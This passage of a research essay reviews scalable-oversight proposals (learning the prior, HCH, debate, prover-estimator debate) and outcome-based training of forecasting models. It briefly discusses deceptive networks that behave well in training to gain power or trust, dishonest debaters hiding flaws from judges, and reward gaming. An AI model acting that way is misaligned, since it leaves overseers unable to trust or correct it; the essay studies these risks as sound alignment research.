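Hubinger suggests in comments that debaters could point out what their opponent would have said if asked a different question. That would expose the contradiction in Cowen's example. But as Hubinger acknowledges for a related method, a contradiction may be spread over too many answers to show a person in a short passage.

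### Whether Z must resemble the network

About a year after Christiano published his scheme, a reader called jon_crescent asked whether the scheme depends on compressing D into something much smaller. If D consisted of the movements of the planets, for example, Z might be the laws of physics. Christiano's original post had suggested that Z could instead be enormous, with machines helping people use it.

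Christiano replied that compression now seemed like the right assumption. The weights of a neural network trained on D are already a compressed version of D, and the scheme only has to do as well as that network. He therefore expected the best Z to be about the same size as the weights. He had moved away from the idea of a much larger text written by M, and thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the unaligned network.

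He was not sure how much progress this was. If Z has to match the network's forecasts, he wrote, it may have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", and finding a form of Z that people can reason with may just restate the original problem. He decided to start with the case where a person has enough time to study a Z of that size in detail. He expected that a solution would then be straightforward to extend to people with limited time, but the difficulties Irving describes suggest otherwise.

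Irving had already written in January 2021 that he thought "z-is-weights is a likely endpoint". On this view, the network would produce statements only when somebody asked for them, with no separate library. He still thought the scheme would add something to debate, because training would also check whether the probabilities were consistent as a whole.

Barnes has described one possible Z of this kind, a network together with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A person who accepted the notes could run the network on a photograph and see which features it had detected. To judge the prior, the person would ask whether the notes fit the network's structure. If the part labelled as a husky detector responded to snow and ignored ears, tail and coat, the person would reject the combination as implausible.

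This would make some jobs much easier. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photographs with the help of a text. The text would be extremely long, because it would have to explain how to find edges and shapes from the brightness of individual pixels. If a network already detected ears and tails, the person could ignore those calculations and reason about the results.

The proposal now looks very similar to interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Barnes compares it to microscope AI, in which people train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without relying on the network's answers. Microscope AI starts with a trained network and looks for an explanation, whereas Christiano's scheme would search directly among things that people can understand. Becker-Kahn suggests that this difference may largely disappear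 if the best Z is more or less the network's weights.

Interpretability would not remove the problem of judging a network's beliefs as a whole. In a reply to Becker-Kahn, Irving wrote that some of what a network has learned is statistical, and that he did not see how tools could convey this to people without a simplifying assumption. Either the gap between the simplified version and the network's full knowledge must be small enough to be safe, or developers must find a way to make the network act only on knowledge that people can interpret.

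### Whether the judge relies on machine generalisation

The scheme is supposed to avoid trusting a neural network to extend lessons from D to a different kind of question in D*. But an amplified person relies on neural networks for help, so the same reader asked whether Christiano still faced the original problem. If the helpers learned to assist people with questions from D and people then used them on D*, the forecasts would depend on how the helpers happened to generalise.

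Christiano answered that developers should never train the helpers on D and then use them on D*, but should train separate helpers for each set or one model on both. Developers can train on D* before anyone knows what will happen, because amplification needs questions and people's answers to them, not outcomes. The reader accepted this answer.

Christiano also had an answer for the parts of Z that people might consult for the first time on D*. Training rewards the model that judges Prior(z) for looking everywhere in the library, because an unnecessary passage is evidence that z is too complicated. The model should therefore have examined every part before anyone uses that part for a forecast, even if only somewhere in the enormous tree of questions that amplification represents. This answer seems weaker than his first, because it doesn't show that a model of realistic size would examine the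 library so thoroughly. Christiano himself said he had become less optimistic about this kind of compression.

Neither answer addresses a network that behaves well in training only to serve its own ends. A later commenter asked how anyone could learn a safe prior from a system whose own prior might be harmful, since whatever made the first prior harmful would have an incentive to corrupt the second. Shah made a related point in a newsletter that Becker-Kahn quotes, arguing that even if training rewards a system for generalising as people do, the system might want power and give human-like answers only to get it. Becker-Kahn agreed and had seen no strong argument against it.

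### Later work

Barnes told AXRP in 2021 that she and Christiano had no version of the method in mind that seemed likely to work. She still thought the direction was right and that completely impractical versions would do roughly what they wanted. A year later, Becker-Kahn asked whether it was time to give up. He thought putting the effort directly into interpretability was one reasonable response, but he remained undecided because the problems seemed more fundamental the longer he considered them.

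Some of these ideas carried over into research on how to make a model's answers reflect what it has learned when people cannot check them. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021, considered a strategy based on imitative generalisation. A computer would search for the changes to a person's picture of the world that let the person make the best predictions with machine help. One obstacle is that the network may use concepts that match none of ours, so no change a person could understand would capture what it has learned.

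More recently, researchers at ARC, as the centre is usually known, have tried to estimate how a network behaves from its internal structure instead of from a sample of its behaviour. One of their rules is never to assume that two neurons are correlated just because they were correlated on 100 samples. Irving's problem is also to estimate something too large to check case by case, but his estimate has to come from what people find plausible.

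The language-model systems described earlier, such as Ellis's, search for hypotheses written in words and weigh them against data. Their hypotheses are short enough to read at a glance, so those experiments did not test whether anyone can judge a body of beliefs too large for one person to read.

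## Reasoning that cannot be broken into steps a person can follow

Amplification and debate both depend on people being able to judge small pieces of a larger argument, but some reliable thinking may not divide into such pieces. Someone fluent in French can translate a sentence without knowing how they do it. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts that people may be able to access a skill like this only by using it. If the sentence were split among helpers who each saw only one word, the translation would get worse.

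A neural network might forecast using patterns in billions of cases, and those patterns might not break down into steps a person could follow. If so, people could not reach the same forecasts by combining their judgements in any way, however many took part and however long they thought.

### Checking a result and finding it

Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) asks whether HCH could match a machine that reasoned like the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them new, and was famous for flashes of insight that he could not explain. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all his claims. But Zhu knew of nobody since who had reasoned in Ramanujan's style, and doubted that breaking reasoning into explicit verbal steps could reproduce the intuitions behind the results.

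One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, and anyone can check that both sides add up to 20,706. A team of clerks could find it by trying every length of street. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solves the problem for streets of every length, including house 6 on a street of 8 and house 1,189 on a street of 1,681.

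A reader replied that this was less mysterious than it sounds. A few lines of algebra turn the puzzle into Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions, and an experienced mathematician might see the connection within a minute. The reader also cited Bruce Berndt, who spent years proving the theorems in Ramanujan's notebooks and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. Ramanujan may therefore be a poor example of thinking without steps. Still, people can check many results they could not have found.

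Machines now produce results of this kind. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses a proof written by an OpenAI model. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but Yuen writes that the Lean version gives him no understanding. He complains that the text introduces the crucial idea as if it were obvious, but he thinks a couple more prompts could have improved the write-up, so the fault may lie in the explanation rather than the reasoning.

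People can accept a mathematical proof without knowing how anyone found it. Forecasts on D* have no proofs, so people need some other reason to trust the thinking behind them.

### What it would cost to take an intuition apart

Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's work, suggested in reply to Zhu that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the machine, learn why its method works, and then reason the same way. He found this plausible but saw no reason to expect it to be quick.

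The amount of compute matters because Christiano hopes HCH can epistemically dominate a computation while using only slightly more compute. This means we would trust HCH's answers whatever we learned about either. In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, he says the aim is for HCH with a compute budget of kn to dominate a computation with a budget of n, for some constant k. If k were 10, HCH would need ten million steps to match a computation of a million steps. If the compute required grew with the square of n, it would need a trillion. Dai thought the requirement might grow faster than any fixed power of n, because understanding the machine could require whole new theories.

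Another commenter suggested that an overseer could reject any computation it could not understand within its budget. This might be enough for safety, but the rejected computations could include the best forecasters.

Dai then asked in a separate post whether Christiano's approach amounted to reverse-engineering. If so, he argued, it was unlikely to compete with ordinary machine learning, which does not require anyone to understand what it builds. Christiano answered that a universal reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. If Ramanujan's hunches about theorems keep turning out to have proofs, people can trust the next one without knowing where it came from.

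The difficulty comes when the same intuition also implies things nobody can check. The intuition may be reliable in general, or only in the cases people can check, and both hypotheses fit the record equally well. Christiano answers that people can extend their trust to the new cases if they found general reliability more plausible to begin with. One reply was that the restricted hypothesis could still end up with a probability of almost 50%, which does not seem safe.

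Christiano thinks the hardest case is a process with its own aims, which might give true answers to earn people's trust and exploit that trust later. Its record of true answers would then be misleading, so people would have to know what was happening inside it.

### Four computations that are hard to match

*Towards formalizing universality* also works through four kinds of computation that HCH might struggle to dominate. In three of them, a computer searches for a program f that correctly answers past questions, then uses f to answer new ones. In each case Christiano imagines HCH as a careful Bayesian that can see the past questions and follow what f does.

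In deduction from learned axioms, f starts with general rules and draws conclusions from them. One rule might be that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. HCH can follow the deductions and check how well the rules predict the past. If they predict it well enough, HCH will accept them, even if they seemed implausible at first, and can then repeat every deduction f makes. This works as long as the rules are about things people can recognise. If they use unfamiliar concepts, HCH must first work out what those concepts refer to.

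In the simulation case, f answers questions by running a physical model of the situation. HCH can use the same kind of reasoning to conclude that the model is accurate. But if f simulates a room atom by atom, and Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation implies a great deal about what they are doing, and perhaps about what they intend, that a list of atomic positions doesn't show. HCH would have to search for a bridging hypothesis, a rule connecting the positions of atoms to facts about people. Christiano hopes, but does not prove, that this would be about as easy as finding the model in the first place, since a model that answers questions about people must already reflect part of the connection.

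Christiano's example of alien reasoning is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a table. Each row and column stands for a statement, and the entry where they meet is supposed to be the probability that both statements are true. The program rules out tables that break certain laws of probability, then chooses the remaining table with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries.

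A small example shows how this might work. Suppose the program knows only that a cut in interest rates would guarantee a rise. Let q be the probability of a cut and p the probability of a rise. With a third row for a statement known to be true, the determinant is q(p − q)(1 − p), which is largest when q is 1/3 and p is 2/3. These values make some sense, because they give equal probability to a cut with a rise, a rise without a cut, and neither. With thousands of unlabelled rows, nobody could see why the program chose its probabilities, even if the forecasts were excellent.

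HCH could easily learn that the program predicts well. Recovering the program's other beliefs, such as the probability of a rate cut, would be hard because HCH would have to discover which row of the table stands for which statement. Christiano hopes the right labels would be worth finding because they explain the restrictions on the table. For example, if one row means "rates fall" and another means "the market rises", a fact people already know explains why the entries must be related as they are.

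HCH would also have to choose between two explanations of the program's success: either the labelled tables merely happen to give good predictions, or the world tends to match tables with large determinants. The second would explain both the restrictions and the good predictions, and Christiano hopes a Bayesian would find it simpler whenever people would accept it on reflection. He calls this discussion speculative. There is a mathematical argument that the method should work, but he does not expect HCH to be able to rely on it, because finding the argument could be harder than finding the program, and other good methods may have no such argument.

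In one case, a reasoner, f, designs a new reasoning method, g, and adopts it with little testing, so HCH has almost no track record by which to judge g. But if HCH already dominates f, it knows whatever reasons f has for expecting g to work, and it can start from those reasons when it tries to understand g. Christiano is fairly optimistic about this case and worries much more about opaque computations that "just work". His argument depends on HCH already dominating f, and if f is a neural network with unexplained intuitions, HCH still faces the earlier problems.

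### Whether people are above a threshold

People who cannot match a machine's reasoning today might still do so with enough copies of themselves, time and writing space. Christiano's *capability amplification* makes this idea precise. A reasoner C is reachable from a reasoner A if A⁺, the amplified version of A, is at least as good as C, or if A can reach some intermediate reasoner that can reach C. An obstruction divides reasoners into a lower and a higher group such that amplifying a member of the lower group never produces a reasoner as good as even one member of the higher group. The universality threshold is the level, if there is one, above which no obstructions remain.

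The main argument that people can follow any reasoning comes from computing. Simple machines can do only the jobs built into them, but a machine that can store and follow arbitrary instructions can run any program, given enough memory and time. A person with a pen and paper can follow arbitrary instructions too. The novelist Greg Egan has argued on these grounds that humans can understand anything, given enough patience and paper.

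Critics reply that a person might need billions of years and a notebook the size of a galaxy to work through the steps. Also, if a billion people each carried out one arithmetical step of a neural network, together they would produce its forecasts exactly, but none of them would have judged whether the forecasts were reasonable. The result would be no safer than running the network on a computer. Human judgement has to guide the steps, and people's ability to follow instructions does not show that their judgement is good enough to do that.

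Christiano makes the question harder by restricting what each copy may see. A long, clever message might persuade a person to sabotage the work, and it would then persuade every copy that saw it. He therefore wants each copy to handle only simple questions. He estimates that ten people could test two million questions a year for such effects, and that testing 100 million would be feasible. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million randomly generated questions included no successful attack, but he would not feel safe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

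This restriction means giving up some human skills. A translator who never sees a whole sentence may eventually be able to do no better than suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano imagines a person who can answer only the billion most common questions, and asks whether enough copies of this person could become arbitrarily intelligent or would get stuck. If they could, a machine could produce reasoning of any sophistication by consulting a huge table of human answers to simple questions often enough. The group could make up for lost expertise by consulting books and experts, but that would expose it to some of the influences the restriction was meant to exclude.

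In a critique published by MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that Christiano's replies answer one objection at a time but seem to make other difficulties worse, and that he can see no single version of the scheme that avoids them all. That criticism seems fair here, because longer messages would preserve more of people's intuition but make manipulation easier.

The trials of short, isolated turns described earlier were too small to show whether there is a threshold. Even if there is one and people are above it, that only guarantees that they would eventually reach the machine's conclusion. To help with D*, they would have to reach it before the outcomes are known, at a price developers would pay.

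### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Even when people can follow each step of an argument, there may be too many steps to check. Debate was supposed to solve this by having an opponent point to the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano tried it with human debaters and judges in 2020. They report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could find, which they call an obfuscated argument.

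They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Quick tests can show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is believed to be far beyond existing computers. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks a suitable number X and claims that no factor is below X and that no factor is above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

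Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But they built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string, and found no way to tell them apart from honest arguments.

A dishonest debater can build a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, says that it implies the answer, and then defends it in the same way. After ten rounds, the chance that all ten claims are false is only about 1 in 1,000, so the debater will probably have reached a true claim that is easy to defend, with the mistake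 hidden in one of the steps that led there.

Suppose a dishonest argument has a million steps and ten of them are wrong. A judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has only about a 1% chance of finding a mistake. The dishonest argument would pass almost as often as an honest one of the same length, so the judge would learn almost nothing from the result. Finding a mistake with 95% probability would take about 300,000 checks. Barnes and Christiano note that, at that point, developers could drop the debate and have every step checked by a model trained to imitate a human.

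An honest debater with expertise often reaches a conclusion through experience and concepts that the judge lacks. To convince the judge, the debater must replace a short piece of expert reasoning with a very long argument in ordinary terms, and their expertise may not help them find mistakes in such an argument. Barnes and Christiano wrote out some partial honest arguments and found that the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of individual steps for the honest side to win, which they consider probably unreasonable.

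Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn its conclusion. The earlier result that debate could settle any question in PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano think that if debaters are limited to quick calculations, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class much closer to NP, in which the judge checks a short proof using random choices.

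Barnes and Christiano suggest that researchers could either find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, or find a way to trust what models learn from data without justifying each conclusion by debate. One example they give of the second approach is learning the prior. But the version of that scheme with a large Z uses debate or amplification to judge Z, so obfuscated arguments could be a problem there too.

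### Prover–estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate that follows the other route. One model, the prover, supports an answer by dividing it into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong. They repeat this with that claim, dividing it further until they reach something a person can judge.

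Suppose an argument depends on 100 steps all being true, but one is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't show that this is too low for any particular step, because it can't identify the sound steps either. If we treat the steps as independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right, so the judge has no good reason to accept it. The prover, which built the argument, is now the side at a disadvantage when neither model can locate the flaw.

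The three researchers prove that an honest debater can win using computation comparable to its opponent's. The theorem assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims make little difference to the conclusion. It also takes the person's judgements of the smallest claims as given. Because the theorem concerns what the best strategies can achieve, it does not show that training would produce models that use them.

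The 100-step argument is not stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An honest prover with 100 true steps could lose if it could not show that each deserved a probability above 99%. As with trees of questions, long proofs are fragile in this way, while forecasts that average many estimates are much more stable. This kind of debate may therefore suit forecasting better than mathematics, at least when no single consideration decides the outcome.

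The new rules protect the judge from false conclusions by excluding arguments that are too fragile. As a result, a machine cannot use prover–estimator debate to establish a correct forecast if the only argument a person could follow is a long chain that is this fragile.

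## Correcting the human prior with outcomes

People can wait and see whether a machine's forecasts come true even when nobody can follow its reasoning. A machine that starts from the human prior and learns from outcomes tends to move away from whatever people got wrong. Until it does, the poor prior makes its forecasts worse, but the total error it adds has an exact limit.

### The most a poor prior can cost

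Suppose a Bayesian forecaster starts with many hypotheses, and one that turns out to predict well has a prior weight of w. The forecaster's probability for a whole series of outcomes is the sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it, each multiplied by its weight. No term in this sum is negative, so

P(series, forecaster) ≥ w × P(series, good hypothesis).

Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives

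−log P(series, forecaster) ≤ −log P(series, good hypothesis) + log(1/w).

The left side is the forecaster's total loss under the logarithmic score, so the forecaster loses at most log(1/w) more than someone who trusted the good hypothesis from the start. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) sets out this derivation. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits, and a forecaster who gives 50% to what happens loses one bit. A forecaster who starts with a prior weight of one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, on the good hypothesis loses at most 20 bits more than someone who trusted it from the start, however long the series is.

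The table shows an extreme case. One hypothesis always assigns the right answer a probability of 100% and starts with a weight of one in 2²⁰. The other always assigns it 50% and starts with the remaining weight.

| Answers seen so far | Total loss in bits | Average loss per question | Probability given to the next right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 50.05% |
| 20 | 19.0 | 0.95 | 75% |
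| 30 | 20.0 | 0.67 | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 0.02 | Almost 100% |

After ten answers, the forecaster is still no better than a coin toss, even though one of the hypotheses has been right every time. By the thirtieth answer, the correction is nearly complete, so a poor prior hurts accuracy mainly when there is little data.

This limit applies only to forecasters who keep what they learn. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) derives the same limit and also considers a forecaster who goes back to the original weights for each new outcome. That forecaster's possible loss grows with the number of outcomes. In the example, they would lose almost a whole bit on every question.

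If the prior gives the good hypothesis a weight of zero, no amount of data can correct it. The same is true if the prior cannot express the hypothesis, as with an older concept-learning system whose 28 building blocks could not describe "the most common colour". These are the only cases in which a prior permanently limits a perfect Bayesian reasoner with unlimited data. Real systems also have to find the good hypothesis first, because they can't keep track of every possible one.

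### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is the best-known case of a machine that started from human judgement and exceeded it. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and played at random at first.

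AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win. A search then explores the promising moves and their likely replies, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and spends more time on moves that keep looking good. Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B 10%, but the search finds that A allows a strong reply. The search might end up spending 70% of its time on B and only 20% on A. These percentages are a better guide to the position than the network's initial probabilities.

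Training then adjusts the network to give those improved percentages without a search, and to predict who won the game. The next search starts from the better network and can improve on it again. This is the same kind of loop as iterated amplification, with the search in place of a person consulting copies of a model.

| Program | Started from | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | Human games | Fan Hui, the European champion | 5–0 |
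| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Human games | Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after three days | The rules | The version that beat Lee | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, after 40 days | The rules | AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had also started from human games | 89–11 |

AlphaGo learned from human games and still beat Lee Sedol, so learning from humans need not limit a system to human performance. The results of AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, suggest that those games were not much of an advantage in the long run. However, AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so we can't attribute all of its improvement over AlphaGo to the absence of human games.

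DeepMind made a fairer comparison by training the same kind of network to imitate human experts. The imitator was better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. This shows the advantage of learning from outcomes over pure imitation, but a program that began with imitation and then learned from outcomes might have ended up at least as strong.

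Most forecasting questions have none of the features that made this possible. The rules of Go determine exactly what position each move leads to, so a program can explore consequences without waiting for them, and every finished game has a definite winner. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself in its first three days, and those games were the same kind of problem as the ones it had to win. Nobody can replay the European Union's decision on Serbia repeatedly to see how often each argument prevails.

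### Silver and Sutton's ceiling

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think that other fields can follow Go's example. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error, with rewards for success. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system usually hits an "impenetrable ceiling" when its rewards come from people who judge its actions without seeing the consequences. If an expert doesn't appreciate a good strategy, the system gets no reward for it and never learns it.

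Silver and Sutton argue that a machine which only imitates human reasoning will inherit its mistakes. A machine trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these views by making hypotheses, running experiments and looking at the results. Silver and Sutton want a machine's rewards to be based on outcomes in the environment, such as exam results for a tutor or measured carbon dioxide for a system that works on climate change.

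"Welcome to the Era of Experience" cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems, as an early success. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. But the paper acknowledges that the success of earlier systems of this kind on closed problems with one precise reward did not extend to open-ended problems where the reward is unclear.

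People can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have produced, as when they preferred machine summaries to human ones. The limit on machine judgement is then what people can recognise, which may be well above what they can produce. Amplification and debate are meant to raise that limit further by giving the judge more help. These points seem right, but more help does not by itself change the judge's prior.

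Christiano's scheme also avoids part of the criticism, because it uses the outcomes in D to choose the background text, and those outcomes can outweigh what people found plausible. Silver and Sutton's argument applies more strongly to D*, where people decide what the chosen text implies and no outcomes are available to correct them.

Rewards from the environment also have drawbacks. A tutor rewarded for exam results may teach to the exam, so Silver and Sutton suggest that users adjust the reward as they notice such problems. They also acknowledge that systems that learn by acting over long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make these systems harder to interpret. The original purpose of using the human prior was to avoid reasoning that people can't endorse.

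### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the starting model

Researchers disagree about whether learning from outcomes enables a language model to do more than it could before that training. In the usual method, the model makes several attempts at a maths or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The prior is the starting model, which has learned mostly from human writing.

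Much of the argument is about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@1 is 1% but its pass@256 is about 92%. The table uses invented figures for two problems to show how training can raise one measure and lower the other.

| | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
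|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

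Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's reasoning on 25 school maths questions that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The starting model was also already fairly likely to produce the reasoning that the trained model used. They conclude that training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, added new ones.

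The developers of ProRL, a method that trains for much longer and tries to keep the model exploring, replied that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve, especially on puzzles where the starting model is weak. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL's models in *The Invisible Leash*, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed every attempt at 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version was right 96% of the time on one attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the first version stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

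Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in principle it could produce any of them. But training can only reward answers the model produces. A perfect Bayesian who gave the right method a weight of one in a million would lose at most 20 bits, but a model that produces the right method once in a million attempts will probably never find it, because training typically allows only 8 or 16 attempts per problem at a time.

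Partial credit can help a model learn to solve problems it initially always fails. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wrote puzzles in a new programming language that no model could have seen before. On one family of puzzles, the starting model failed all 128 attempts, and training that rewarded only complete solutions did not help. The researchers then rewarded the model for each test its program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, before its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

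This is hard to describe as merely bringing out what the model could already do. But in other experiments by Sun and colleagues, trained models still did badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution from those they had practised.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide progress. They tracked problems that a starting model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solved. If a model solves a problem even once in every eight attempts, its pass@256 is already close to 100%, so more practice on that problem can barely raise it but can make the model's answers less varied, which hurts it on other problems. On two harder sets of problems, the last 15 of 20 passes through the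 training data raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts failed, its pass@256 on the harder sets rose above the starting model's. There were no correct attempts to reinforce, so training could only make the wrong ones less likely. These experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model, and larger models may behave differently.

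*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three learned each operation almost perfectly, but none could combine them on the test problems. Reinforcement learning did not improve two of them. The third, which had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, rose from 0% to 48%. Given just 100 worked combinations first, all three improved substantially with reinforcement learning, one of them from 6% to 45%.

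Studies that look inside models haven't settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which answers the model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 reasoning-related internal features that seem to appear only during training.

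On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes reliable, but it can also produce new solutions when partial credit or an occasional lucky attempt leads the model to them. The starting model limits what training is likely to find, but does not set an absolute limit.

Better forecasting may mostly require making a model's rare successes reliable. Pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is right, makes little sense for a yes/no forecast, because a model that guesses will soon give the right answer. A planner can't know beforehand which attempt to believe, so a model that reasons well about an election once in 100 attempts is useless to them. A model that did so every time could be better than any person.

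### Training forecasters on resolved questions

A developer can train a forecaster in much the same way, using questions whose answers are already known. Suppose a model forecasts an event three times, giving probabilities of 30%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. If the reward is the negative of the Brier score, the rewards are −0.49, −0.16 and −0.04. Training then makes the reasoning behind the 80% forecast more likely. That reasoning may just have been lucky on a single question, but over thousands of questions training reinforces ways of reasoning that make forecasts more accurate.

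Benjamin Turtel and his co-authors have developed several versions of this idea. In the first, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model wrote pairs of forecasts for questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and learned to prefer the one closer to the outcome. They also trained a version on randomised outcomes, to check that the model was learning from the real outcomes and not just from extra exposure to the material.

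Ranking forecasts by closeness to the outcome could push a model towards overconfidence. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 5% is closer nine times out of ten, although 10% is the better forecast. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and his co-authors trained models on about 100,000 past questions, 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic. They gave the models news articles from before each question's forecast date. Their best system combined seven training runs and got a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, significantly better than much larger models. In simulated betting on Polymarket it made $52, a return of 10%. Some of the advantage may have come from combining seven runs, which reduces noise without making any single run better at predicting events.

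In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used proper scoring rules to train Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The training improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened. It also beat a model from the same family that was seven times larger but without this training, both on questions the researchers constructed and on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

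Nikhil Chandak and co-authors have extended outcome training to open-ended questions, where the model has to predict what will happen and estimate how likely it is. Lucky guesses are rarer on these questions because there are many possible answers instead of two.

*FutureWorld* (2026) points out that the earlier forecasters trained on outcomes were given information collected in advance, so they never learned what to look for. Its own model trains on a continuing stream of live questions and does its own research. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also let a model search for evidence while training it on just over 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. They filtered out pages published after each question's cutoff, because a model that could read the answer would learn nothing about forecasting.

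After training, the model made 2.25 searches per forecast instead of 3.8, and its calibration improved by 30–40%. It scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With only 265 questions, that difference is too small to mean much, but it is impressive that a small model did about as well at roughly 5% of the cost.

These results show that training on outcomes can improve on what a model has learned from human writing, even on noisy questions about politics and business. The kind of improvement is less clear. Better calibration could come largely from learning to be less confident, which applying a simple formula to the forecasts could also achieve. Afifi and colleagues' model got better results with fewer searches, which suggests that it also learned something about using evidence. But none of these experiments tests whether a model has come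 to favour a hypothesis people would have dismissed.

### When the answers come late or never

A system that learns from outcomes has to wait for them. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs real trials, however good the system that designed it, and they think such delays may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. A forecaster could learn from twelve rounds of monthly questions in a year, but would have to wait ten years to learn from a single round of ten-year questions.

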